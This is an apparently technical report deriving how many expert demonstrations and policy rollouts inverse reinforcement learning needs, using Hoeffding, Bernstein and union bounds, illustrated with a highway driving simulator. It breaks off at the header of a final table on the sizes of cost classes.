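# How many demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning needs: finite-sample bounds over classes of cost functions

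## The expected-cost gap between a learner and an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring, from recordings of an expert at work, a reward or cost function that explains the expert's behaviour. It is also called inverse optimal control or structural estimation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that economists and cognitive scientists often want the recovered function for its own sake, while machine learning researchers mostly want a program that imitates or forecasts the expert's behaviour. Past uses include predicting the behaviour of taxi drivers and planning the footsteps of four-legged robots.

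Demonstrations are expensive to collect, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a central question is how many recorded runs of the expert a learner needs to imitate well. The answer depends on how we define good imitation and on which cost functions the learner considers.

### States, actions and discounted cost

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over start states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. These chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

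A useful example is a small version of the driving simulator from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). A car travels along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The state records which lane the car is in, or whether it is off the road to the left or right, and where the other cars are. The five actions are steering into each of the three lanes and driving off the road on either side. Because the speed is fixed, the driver sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. The simulation takes ten steps a second.

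A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a random start state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. An expert trajectory is one independent recorded run of the expert, and m is the number of expert trajectories. A rollout is a run of the learner's policy.

A cost function c assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and lower numbers are better. For the highway, let the cost be 1 on any step in which the car is in a collision, 0.5 on any other step off the road, and 0 otherwise. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so maximising reward is equivalent to minimising cost. Abbeel and Ng maximise rewards, while Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, minimise costs. This report uses costs from here on.

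Later costs count for less because a cost t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving. A car that leaves the road for one second, starting two seconds into the run, incurs a discounted cost of about 3.9. The same second off the road a minute into the run adds about 0.01. The worst possible run, in collision at every step forever, has a discounted cost of 100.

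Chance enters through the start state, the traffic and the policy's own random choices, so the quantity of interest is a mean. The expected cost of policy π under cost c is

J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over all the runs that π could produce, each weighted by its probability.

### Matching the expert under a cost nobody has written down

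Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known cost and looks for a policy that makes J_c(π) small. Abbeel and Ng observed that the cost is often hard to specify. A driver, for example, trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

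The learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward function, along with m trajectories from an expert, who need not be optimal. It must produce a policy whose expected reward, under the true but unknown reward function, is at most a small ε below the expert's. In driving, for example, the learner cannot just replay a recorded drive, because the traffic is different each time.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of the two drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm then had to reproduce each style. One style put avoiding collisions first, and another aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The road, the car and the actions were identical, so the learner could infer the intended style only from the demonstration. In the collision-seeking style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. In the careful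 style, it averaged 0 and 0.0001 respectively. These figures compare behaviour rather than performance, because nobody had specified a true reward for these drives against which to score the learned policies.

The guarantee concerns only the learner's performance, so the learner need not recover the true cost. The demonstrations may not determine that cost, because a cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

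### The largest gap over a class of costs

How can a learner do well under a cost it does not know? Ho and colleagues spell out the approach common to this family of methods. Fix a cost class C, a set of candidate cost functions, and assume that the true cost is somewhere in it. (The name for this assumption is realizability.) For each candidate c, the cost gap is

J_c(π) − J_c(expert),

the amount by which policy π does worse than the expert under c. Then choose the policy whose largest gap is smallest:

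minimise over π the maximum over c in C of [ J_c(π) − J_c(expert) ].

If the largest gap over the candidate costs is at most ε, the gap under the true cost is also at most ε, because the true cost is one of the candidates, so the learner doesn't need to identify it.

Suppose C holds two costs for the highway, one that counts collisions and one that counts time off the road. The expert's expected costs are 1 and 5. A learner that spends less time off the road has expected costs of 2 and 3. Its gaps are +1 and −2, so the largest gap is 1. If the true cost counts collisions, the learner is worse than the expert by 1. If it counts time off the road, the learner is better by 2, but the objective ignores that improvement. This criterion is cautious, and the drawback of that caution grows with the number of candidate costs a policy has to satisfy at once.

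A perfect copy of the expert has a gap of zero under every cost, so a learner that can represent the expert's policy can always bring the largest gap to zero or below. Swamy and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the function that best distinguishes the learner from the expert. They assume that the true reward and the expert's policy belong to the sets the players choose from. They also assume that the reward class contains the negative of each of its members, so the largest gap can never be negative, because a policy that beats the expert on one function loses by the same amount on its negative. The statistical difficulty is there whichever algorithm is used to solve the game.

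### Two unknown expectations, two sets of samples

The gap contains two expectations, and in general the learner knows neither.

The expert's expected cost J_c(expert) depends on the expert's policy, which the learner has never seen. What it has is m recorded trajectories. For any candidate c it can add up the discounted cost along each recording and take the average:

Ĵ_c(expert) = (1/m) × (sum over the m expert trajectories of each one's discounted cost under c).

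The hat marks a quantity computed from samples. The recordings do not depend on c, so the learner can score the same m drives under every cost in the class without more demonstrations from the expert.

The learner's own expected cost J_c(π) involves a policy that the learner does know. If it also knows the transition probabilities, and the problem is small enough, it can simply calculate J_c(π), and the expert's side is then the only source of sampling error. On a real road it has to try the policy out: n rollouts of π, scored under c and averaged, give Ĵ_c(π). Ho and colleagues replace both expectations by averages in this way and take the maximum of

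Ĵ_c(π) − Ĵ_c(expert)

over the class. This is the empirical gap.

A learner with access to a simulator can generate new rollouts whenever its policy changes, but the expert data stay fixed. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, attribute much of the difficulty to the learner fitting its reward to the same finite set of demonstrations throughout training while the distribution of its own trajectories changes with its policy. An analysis has to control both sources of error.

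### Why accuracy for one cost is not enough

If the cost function is chosen before seeing the data, its average over independent recordings is an unbiased estimate of its expected value, and the estimate tends to get closer to that value as recordings are added. But the learner chooses the cost after seeing the data, by picking the one with the largest empirical gap. That gap can be large because the learner really does badly under that cost or because sampling error inflated it.

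Suppose there are 1,000 candidate costs, the learner's true gap is zero under all of them, and the empirical gap for each has a 1% chance of exceeding 5. Someone who chooses one cost in advance would be misled 1% of the time. If the errors were independent across costs, the maximum empirical gap would exceed 5 in all but about 4 cases in 100,000. The errors are not independent, because the gap for every cost is computed from the same recordings. This can weaken the effect considerably, but it isn't guaranteed to.

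Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) face the same problem in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, where the learner sees the expert's observations but not its actions. They compare learner and expert by the largest difference in means over a class of test functions, which they estimate from one sample of each. They point out that taking the maximum biases the estimate even though each average is unbiased, so they bound the error for all the test functions simultaneously.

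A rich enough class of cost functions causes a problem far worse than a bias. Suppose the highway state records the exact position of every car as real numbers, and the traffic is random enough that no single state has positive probability at any step. Let V be the set of all states that occur in m recorded expert drives, and let c_V be the cost that is 0 in the states of V and 1 in every other state.

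Under c_V, the recorded drives have cost 0, so the expert's empirical cost is 0. Now suppose the learner is a perfect copy of the expert, and roll it out on fresh traffic. With probability 1, it never passes through exactly the same state as any in the recordings, so it incurs a cost of 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100. The empirical gap is therefore 100, the largest value possible with costs between 0 and 1 at this discount factor. The true gap is 0, because identical policies have the same expected cost under any cost function. The error comes entirely from the expert's empirical average, since the expert would also incur a cost of 100 under c_V on a new drive.

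More demonstrations do not help. Ten million drives still leave almost every state unvisited, and V simply grows to include the new ones.

Although no number of demonstrations is enough to estimate all costs of this type together, one is enough for any cost fixed before recording. Such a cost is 0 on a list of states chosen in advance and 1 elsewhere. With probability 1 the expert visits none of the listed states, so a single recorded drive has an empirical cost of 100, which equals the expected cost.

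In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) warn that in practice, inverse reinforcement learning "can easily overfit" a finite dataset when the class contains every possible cost function. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never occur in the demonstrations, and a learner that matches the recorded frequencies exactly must avoid all of those pairs "simply due to lack of data". They add a penalty that makes some cost functions harder to choose than others.

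Ruling out jagged costs like c_V does not solve the problem in high dimensions. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) studies the parallel problem for generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. The paper compares two identical Gaussian distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which allows only test functions of limited slope. The true distance is zero, but the distance between a set of examples drawn from each stays above 1 for any number of examples that is polynomial in the dimension.

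### Uniform convergence, ε and δ

What the learner needs is a statement about all the candidate costs at once. The empirical expected costs of the expert converge uniformly over C if, for every accuracy ε > 0 and every failure probability δ between 0 and 1, some number m of trajectories is enough to ensure that

with probability at least 1 − δ, |Ĵ_c(expert) − J_c(expert)| ≤ ε for every c in C.

In the definition, "for every c" comes after "with probability", so one draw of the demonstrations must give good estimates for all costs in the class at once, including whichever one the learner goes on to pick. If "for every c" came first, the definition would require only that each cost taken alone is probably estimated well, which is true of every cost that is 0 on a list fixed beforehand and 1 elsewhere. Simovici's *Learning via Uniform Convergence* calls a sample ε-representative if it gives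 good estimates for all the rules in a class of prediction rules at once. The same definition applies to the learner's side, with n rollouts of π in place of the m demonstrations.

Neither ε nor δ can be zero in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain δ with a person who tastes a few papayas on an island where 70% of the fruit is good, and by bad luck gets only bad ones. Similarly, the road might happen to be empty in every recording of an expert driver, so that none of them shows how the expert deals with a slow car ahead. δ is the chance of drawing a sample that misleading. The accuracy ε allows for the finer details that even a fair sample misses. It is measured in discounted cost. On the highway, where a run costs between 0 and 100, an ε of 5 is roughly the cost of half a second in collision near the start of the drive.

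Whether uniform convergence holds at a reasonable m depends heavily on C, which the learner must choose before seeing the data. The class can be too small. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives the extreme case of a class that contains only constant functions. A constant cost gives every policy the same total, so the gap is always zero and a single demonstration estimates it perfectly, even if the learner drives into other cars. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, state that for generative networks the class of test functions has to be large enough to identify the true distribution and small enough "to go beyond memorizing samples".

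One class between the extremes is a list of a thousand weightings of collisions, lane choice and time off the road, drawn up before anyone records the expert. The list can be used to distinguish a careful driver from a reckless one, and it does not include c_V. The designer has to assume that the true cost is on the list and defend that assumption on other grounds.

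## Estimating one cost function: range, discount factor and trajectory length

Suppose the designer fixes a single cost function, such as the highway cost for collisions and time off the road, before anyone records the expert. How many recorded drives m does the learner need for their average discounted cost to be within ε of the expert's expected cost, with probability at least 1 − δ?

### Hoeffding's inequality for whole runs

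Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. Let X₁, …, X_m be independent random numbers with the same mean μ, and suppose that each always falls in the same interval of width B. Then, for every ε > 0,

P( |average of the X's − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/B²).

The factor 2 arises because the proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately. For overestimates, Markov's inequality implies that, for any λ > 0, the chance that the average exceeds μ by ε or more is at most the mean of exp(λ × (sum of the X's − mμ)) divided by exp(λmε). Because the X's are independent, this mean is a product of m separate means, one for each X. Each is at most exp(λ²B²/8) because each X stays within an interval of width B. The chance is therefore at most exp(mλ²B²/8 − λmε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε/B², where it equals exp(−2mε²/B²).

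In our case X_i is the discounted cost of the i-th recorded run, μ is J_c(expert), and B is the trajectory range, the width of the interval that holds any run's discounted cost. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (B²/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

The sample size m is proportional to the square of B/ε, so halving the error ε quadruples the number of drives. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra drives, because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With B = 10 and ε = 1, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises m from 185 to 726. This matters when a learner has to guard against errors in many costs at once. The number of states and actions does not appear in the formula.

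The sample size m counts trajectories because the proof replaces the mean of a product with a product of means, which requires independence. Separate drives from fresh random starts are independent. Successive steps of one drive aren't, because the car's position depends on where it was a tenth of a second earlier. If an expert tosses a coin before each drive to decide whether to spend all of it in the right lane or off the road, a recording of one drive contains the result of one coin toss, whether it has a thousand steps or a million.

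Abbeel and Ng estimated each driving style from a single two-minute trajectory of 1,200 steps. For m = 1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by 1.36B, which is more than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing about those estimates. Abbeel and Ng still judged the imitation successful in all five styles. Each drive contains many loosely related encounters with other cars, but a guarantee based on them would need an assumption about how quickly the dependence between steps decays.

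The samples can be policies instead of trajectories. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) draw K policies from a probability distribution over the policies an expert may be following, so K replaces m. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a policy lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so 1/(1−γ) replaces B. They bound the mean error by combining two cases. The error is within Hoeffding's limit with probability 1 − δ and is at most 1/(1−γ) otherwise, with δ set to 2/√K. Their proof has a gap because they apply the inequality at one state but state the result for the largest error over all states, which requires a further argument.

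### The trajectory range

A run's discounted cost is lowest when every step costs c_min, the smallest one-step cost, and highest when every step costs c_max, the largest. Since the discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ), the total lies between c_min/(1−γ) and c_max/(1−γ), and

B = (c_max − c_min)/(1−γ).

For an undiscounted run of exactly H steps, each step has weight 1, so B = H(c_max − c_min). In the highway example, with costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, B is 100. Estimating the expected cost to within 5 at δ = 0.05 then takes 738 drives.

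Adding a constant k to every one-step cost moves both ends of the interval by k/(1−γ), so the width stays the same. It also adds k/(1−γ) to the expected cost of every policy, which cancels in the cost gap. A cost that varies between 1,000 and 1,001 is therefore as easy to estimate as one between 0 and 1. This argument requires every run to have the same total weight. If runs can end early, for example at the first collision, a constant adds more to long runs than to short ones and can change which policy has the lower expected cost.

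A wider range of rewards requires more trajectories. Abbeel and Ng allow rewards between −1 and 1, an interval of width 2, so the formula gives four times as many trajectories as for rewards between 0 and 1 at the same ε.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

Putting the range into the sample size gives

m ≥ (c_max − c_min)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²).

If one-step costs lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, then γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 give a range of 10 and m = 185. Raising γ to 0.99 with the same ε gives a range of 100 and m = 18,445, about a hundred times as many. If ε is instead set to a tenth of the range, so 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, m is 185 in both.

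So the factor (1−γ)^−2 is the price of an absolute accuracy. A longer effective horizon stretches the scale of possible costs, and a fixed ε becomes a smaller fraction of it. Relative to the range, the discount factor cancels. (Whether some better method could avoid the factor at a fixed absolute accuracy is a separate question.)

Published sample sizes can appear to disagree because they measure error on different scales. Abbeel and Ng use an absolute error, and their number of trajectories contains 1/(1−γ)². *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) multiplies all values by 1 − γ, which turns a discounted total into a weighted average per step. Its guarantee for the learned policy needs (32R²/ε²) ln(2d/δ) trajectories, rounded up, where d is the number of features used to build the reward and R is the largest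 absolute value of a feature. This formula does not contain γ, but writing its ε as 1 − γ times an absolute error brings back the factor 1/(1−γ)².

The accuracy needed depends on the task. An error of a tenth of the range means knowing the average cost per step to within 0.1, which is coarse for collisions. An error that large could hide most of the difference between Abbeel and Ng's careful driving style and the one that aimed to hit other cars. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 18,445 drives, whatever the discount factor.

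### Cutting runs short

The calculation so far assumes infinitely long recordings. If each recording stops after H steps, the missing steps have a total weight of γ^H/(1−γ). Suppose the learner counts them at c_min. Then the recorded total is too low by at most

γ^H (c_max − c_min)/(1−γ) = γ^H B.

This is a bias, and it does not shrink as recordings accumulate. To keep it at or below some level η, it is enough to take

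H ≥ ln(B/η)/ln(1/γ).

The right-hand side is at most ln(B/η)/(1−γ), so the necessary length is at most the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), times a logarithm. Abbeel and Ng use the same rule to truncate their runs.

The bias and the sampling error must add up to at most ε. The table below allows ε/10 for the bias and 9ε/10 for the sampling error, with costs between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 and ten steps per second.

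| γ | ε | Trajectories | Steps in each | Recorded steps | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 228 | 44 | 10,032 | 17 minutes |
| 0.99 | 1 | 22,771 | 688 | 15,666,448 | 435 hours |
| 0.99 | 10 | 228 | 459 | 104,652 | 2.9 hours |

At a fixed absolute error, the number of recorded steps grows like (1−γ)^−3, apart from a logarithmic factor. Two of the three powers come from the number of trajectories and one from their length. At a fixed relative error, only the power from trajectory length remains. This is why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result still depends on the discount factor. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, it requires trajectories of 42 steps at γ = 0.9 and 437 steps at γ = 0.99.

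Runs of equal length use as many steps on late costs, which hardly count, as on early ones. Poiani, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning*, study runs of different lengths. They average the cost at each step t over the n_t runs that reach it. As long as at least one run goes the full H steps, the result is an unbiased estimate of the H-step cost. Hoeffding's inequality also has a form for quantities with unequal ranges, in which the sum of the squared ranges replaces mB². Applied to these runs, for costs between 0 and 1, it gives an error of at most

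√( ½ ln(2/δ) × sum over t of a_t/n_t ), with a_t = γ^t (γ^t + γ^(t+1) − 2γ^H)/(1−γ).

The numbers a_t fall quickly with t. Poiani and colleagues show that, if the budget is large enough, making n_t proportional to √a_t (with some rounding) gives an interval at most √2 times as wide as the one from the best schedule.

For the 435-hour case in the table, this schedule needs about 4.5 million steps, 29% of the original figure. But it starts around 45,000 drives, twice as many as before, and stops most of them early. That suits a simulator that can reset instantly. The equal-length plan may well be less work for an expert driver who has to set up each drive.

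### Stopping at a random time

Instead of stopping at a fixed step, the learner can remove the bias with a random stopping time. After each recorded step, let the recording continue with probability γ and stop otherwise, regardless of what has happened in the run. Step t is then part of the recording with probability γ^t. Adding up the recorded costs without any discounting gives a total whose mean is

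E[c(s₀, a₀)] + γ E[c(s₁, a₁)] + γ² E[c(s₂, a₂)] + … = J_c.

The stopping time has a geometric distribution, and the average recording has 1/(1−γ) steps, with no extra logarithm.

This total is unbounded because a recording can be arbitrarily long, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The random length also adds noise. If every step costs 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of an infinite run is always exactly 100. The total over a randomly stopped run also averages 100, but its standard deviation is 99.5.

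A simple repair is to use only the cost of the last recorded step, divided by 1 − γ. The chance that step t is the last one is (1−γ)γ^t, so the mean is again J_c. This estimate always lies between c_min/(1−γ) and c_max/(1−γ), an interval of width B, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same m as for infinite runs. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, m is 18,445 drives averaging 100 steps each. That is about 1.8 million steps, less than an eighth of the 15.7 million in the table.

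Using only one step of each drive improves the guarantee, which seems odd. This happens because Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range, which is the same whether the learner uses the whole drive or one step. In practice the whole drive usually gives a much steadier estimate, but proving this requires an inequality that takes the variance into account.

### When the variance is small

Bernstein's inequality uses both the range B and the variance σ² of a run's discounted cost:

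P( |average − J_c| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −mε² / (2σ² + (2/3)Bε) ).

Solving for m gives

m ≥ ( 2σ²/ε² + 2B/(3ε) ) ln(2/δ).

The variance has replaced B² in the term with 1/ε². The range still appears, but only to the first power and divided by ε. For B = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, where Hoeffding's inequality asks for 18,445 trajectories, the results are:

| Standard deviation σ of a run's cost | Trajectories by Bernstein's inequality |
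|---|---|
| 50 (the largest possible) | 18,691 |
| 10 | 984 |
| 1 | 254 |

Bernstein's inequality gives the better bound here when σ is below about 49.7. Reducing an already small variance helps little, because the range term alone requires 246 trajectories even at σ = 0.

The size of σ depends largely on how the costs at different steps of a run are correlated. In *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, Poiani, Metelli and colleagues (2024) split the variance of the estimate into contributions from each step. Step t contributes γ^(2t) times the variance of its own cost, plus twice the sum of its discounted covariances with the costs of all later steps.

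Suppose two drivers both have an expected cost of 50 at γ = 0.99. One tosses a fair coin at every step to set that step's cost to 0 or 1. The other tosses once at the start and uses the result for the whole drive. For the first driver, the covariances are zero, σ² is about 12.6, and 339 trajectories are enough. For the second, σ² is 2,500 and Bernstein's inequality gives no improvement over Hoeffding's. A learner that keeps only the last step of each randomly stopped run gets 0 or 100 with equal probability from either driver, so it gains nothing from the independence of the first driver's steps. Estimating the first driver's cost accurately enough would take about 270,000 recorded steps with complete runs of 688 steps, compared with 1.8 million with the last-step method.

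The split also shows why no schedule of run lengths fixed in advance is best for every problem. If only the first step has a variable cost, later steps add no information, but if only the last step does, a run has to reach it to be useful. Poiani and colleagues propose an algorithm that divides its sampling budget into batches and chooses the next run lengths using variances and covariances estimated from the data so far. But the lengths then depend on the costs already observed, so the estimate is no longer unbiased.

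The learner seldom knows σ² beforehand, but an upper bound is enough. Some versions of Bernstein's inequality instead use the sample variance, with larger constants. The variance depends on both the policy and the cost function. A driver who never collides but often changes lanes may have zero variance under a collision cost and a large variance under a cost on lane choice.

### Planning with a smaller discount factor

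Since a long horizon requires so many trajectories, a learner might use a discount factor γ̂ below the true one. For estimating a single cost, this does not improve the Hoeffding guarantee. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the true effective horizon is 100, using a shorter horizon h = 1/(1−γ̂) can make the estimate too low by up to 100 − h, and the sampling error is at most h√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). At δ = 0.05, the square root is below 1 with two or more trajectories, so the sum of these two bounds is smallest at h = 100.

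Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a shorter horizon can help when the learner infers a reward from scarce data and then plans with it. (They use "effective horizon" for the horizon the learner chooses, which may differ from the true one.) Their expert follows an optimal policy for a true reward between 0 and R_max and a true discount factor γ₀. The learner sees N state-action pairs, fits a reward together with γ̂, and adopts the policy that is optimal for the pair. Its loss is its largest shortfall from the expert over all start states, measured with the true reward and γ₀. According to their main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

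(2R_max/(1−γ̂)²) √( ln(|S||Π|/(2δ)) / (2N) ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)).

Here |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ̂ for some candidate reward. The first term covers the error in the learned reward and grows with γ̂. The second is the error from planning for the wrong horizon and vanishes when γ̂ = γ₀. Unlike the error in estimating one fixed cost function, the first term contains the square of the horizon, so a γ̂ below γ₀ can minimise the sum. Xu and colleagues also claim that |Π| grows with γ̂, so that a long horizon lets the learner fit its limited data with a larger class of policies.

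The proof does not support this. The appendix derives a reward error that grows like √N, whereas the theorem has 1/√N, and the accompanying explanation does not resolve the conflict. Part of the claim about |Π| is that only one policy is optimal at γ̂ = 0, which is true only if all the candidate rewards favour the same action in each state. Otherwise every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward at γ̂ = 0, so the class is already at its largest there. The samples in the proof are also independent pairs with uniformly drawn states, so N is not the number of trajectories.

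The bound is very loose even as stated. With 100 states, γ₀ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, no policy can lose more than 100, but getting the bound down to 50 takes about 550,000 pairs even when |Π| = 1.

The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four small grid tasks, three with 100 states and one with 225. One algorithm finds the reward by linear programming. The other, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, matches the expert's feature counts while keeping the policy as random as possible. For the linear-programming method, the true discount factor was 0.99. They used 80% of the data to learn a reward with each of 20 smaller discount factors, and the remaining 20% to pick the best factor. They scored the learned policy by counting the states in which it chose a different action from the expert.

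All 20 candidate values of γ̂ were below 0.99, so it means little that the chosen one was too. However, a policy learned at 0.99 made more errors than the one learned at the chosen γ̂ in all four tasks. Choosing γ̂ on the held-out data also did nearly as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

The best γ̂ was high when data were scarcest, dropped sharply as data were added, and then rose again, whereas the theorem predicts that it only rises with the amount of data. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations a long horizon helps because it extends what the learner has seen to neighbouring states. This is plausible, but their bound does not include that benefit. The score also differs from a cost gap, because it counts a wrong action in a state the car almost never reaches as much as one in a state it visits often.

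In the tests of the maximum entropy method, the true horizon was 20 undiscounted steps. For each shorter horizon, Xu and colleagues collected new recordings of matching length and kept the total number of recorded steps constant. A horizon of 5 therefore had four times as many independent recordings as a horizon of 20, which may explain some of its advantage.

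## Estimating every cost in a finite class from demonstrations and rollouts

A learner that picks its cost function after seeing the demonstrations needs estimates that hold for every candidate at once. Suppose we fix a class C of N cost functions before recording the expert, and let B be at least as large as the trajectory range of each. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the estimation error for one cost, and a union bound extends this to all N.

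### From one cost to N

For any single cost c in the class, the probability that the average cost over m expert trajectories differs from J_c(expert) by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2mε²/B²).

The union bound then limits the chance of an error anywhere in the class. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. This is true however the events depend on each other, because the sum counts every outcome in which something goes wrong at least once. Adding up N equal terms gives

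P( |Ĵ_c(expert) − J_c(expert)| ≥ ε for some c in C ) ≤ 2N exp(−2mε²/B²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the finite-class theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in the class is within ε of its true value if

m ≥ (B²/(2ε²)) ln(2N/δ).

For costs between 0 and 1 at γ = 0.9, the range is B = 10. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, estimating one cost takes 185 drives, and estimating 1,000 costs takes 530. To keep the total failure probability at 5%, each of the 1,000 estimates may fail with probability at most 1 in 20,000. Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially with the number of drives m, so making each failure a thousand times rarer takes only 345 more drives.

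If the costs have different ranges, the same m drives give each cost c a margin of error of B_c √(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)), where B_c is the range of c. Costs with small ranges therefore have a smaller margin of error than the theorem's bound for the whole class.

Swamy and colleagues state the result more generally and describe its proof as standard. Their Lemma A.1 covers any C deterministic functions of one random variable, each with range R. On the order of (R²/ε²) log(C/δ) samples are enough to estimate all C means to within ε. In our case, the random variable is a whole trajectory and each function is the trajectory's total discounted cost under one member of the class, so their C is our N and their R is our B. The lemma omits the constants, but its proof contains the same expression, 2C exp(−2mε²/R²). The functions need not be costs, and Swamy and colleagues apply the lemma to pairs of a policy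 and a reward.

The list must exist before the drives are recorded. If a designer later adds a cost that the recordings suggested, N must also count every cost that other recordings might have suggested. Adding c_V would make N infinite, because c_V is tailored to the recorded states and the recordings might have contained any of infinitely many sets of states.

### Both sides of the gap

The cost gap also contains J_c(π), the learner's expected cost. Suppose the learner fixes one policy π and then draws n fresh rollouts from it, independent of the demonstrations. There are two ways to bound the error in the empirical gap.

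The simpler way is to bound the two means separately. If every Ĵ_c(expert) and every Ĵ_c(π) is within ε/2 of its true value, then every gap is within ε. There are now 2N estimates that could fail, so the theorem with ε/2 in place of ε and 2N in place of N gives

m and n both at least (2B²/ε²) ln(4N/δ).

In the example with 1,000 costs, that is 2,258 demonstrations and 2,258 rollouts.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) derive the same formula in *Reward Compatibility*. They score a reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance under it, and they divide the allowed error equally between the estimates of the expert's performance and the best performance. For a finite set R of rewards and runs of H steps, their proof gives (2H²/ε²) ln(4|R|/δ) expert trajectories, which is the formula above with B = H. However, their rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a run's total has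 a range of 2H, and their argument needs four times as many trajectories as the paper states.

Bounding the difference directly takes fewer runs. For a fixed cost, the empirical gap is a sum of m + n independent terms. Each demonstration contributes its discounted cost divided by m, a quantity with range B/m, and each rollout contributes a quantity with range B/n. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the form for unequal ranges, and the sum of the squared ranges here is

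m(B/m)² + n(B/n)² = B²(1/m + 1/n).

The chance that the empirical gap for one cost is off by ε or more is therefore at most 2 exp(−2ε²/(B²(1/m + 1/n))). The union bound over N costs then leads to the condition

1/m + 1/n ≤ 2ε² / (B² ln(2N/δ)).

With m = n, the example now needs 1,060 runs of each kind, less than half as many as before. Separate bounds allow for both averages being off by ε/2 in the directions that make the combined error largest. Independent errors rarely combine this way, so the direct bound can require fewer runs. A small part of the reduction comes from bounding N estimates instead of 2N.

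The learner may have trained π on the same demonstrations. Given the demonstrations, π is fixed and the costs of its fresh rollouts still have mean J_c(π), so Hoeffding's proof still holds. But if the learner uses the rollouts to choose among policies, the condition no longer applies to the policy it chooses.

The separate bounds are still useful because the expert's bound does not involve π, so the learner can reuse it when the policy changes. The direct bound applies to a single policy and its rollouts.

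### Trading rollouts for demonstrations

Demonstrations take an expert's time, while rollouts in a simulator may cost next to nothing. Write K for (B²/(2ε²)) ln(2N/δ), the number of demonstrations needed when the learner knows J_c(π) exactly. The direct condition is then 1/m + 1/n ≤ 1/K. In the example K is 529.8, and the possible combinations include these:

| Rollouts n | Demonstrations m |
|---|---|
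| 600 | 4,531 |
| 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 2,000 | 721 |
| 10,000 | 560 |
| 100,000 | 533 |
| unlimited | 530 |

Increasing the number of rollouts from 1,060 to 10,000 nearly halves the number of demonstrations needed. Further rollouts save almost no demonstrations, because the remaining error comes from estimating the expert's average, and simulation provides no information about the expert. Even unlimited rollouts can save at most half the demonstrations needed when there are equal numbers of each.

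If a demonstration costs r times as much as a rollout, the cheapest combination is m = K(1 + 1/√r) demonstrations and n = K(1 + √r) rollouts. At r = 100, that means 583 demonstrations and 5,829 rollouts, so the learner should draw only ten times as many rollouts as demonstrations, even though rollouts are a hundred times cheaper. Together they cost as much as about 641 demonstrations, compared with 1,071 if the learner used equal numbers of each.

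When rollouts are easy to collect, dividing ε unequally between the separate bounds can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Allowing an error of 0.9 for the expert and 0.1 for the learner takes 697 demonstrations and 56,449 rollouts. With that many rollouts, the direct bound needs only 535 demonstrations.

### Why a million costs need so few extra drives

The number of candidate costs appears only inside a logarithm. For B = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sample sizes are:

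| Costs in the class | Runs of each kind, separate bounds | Runs of each kind, direct bound | Demonstrations with unlimited rollouts |
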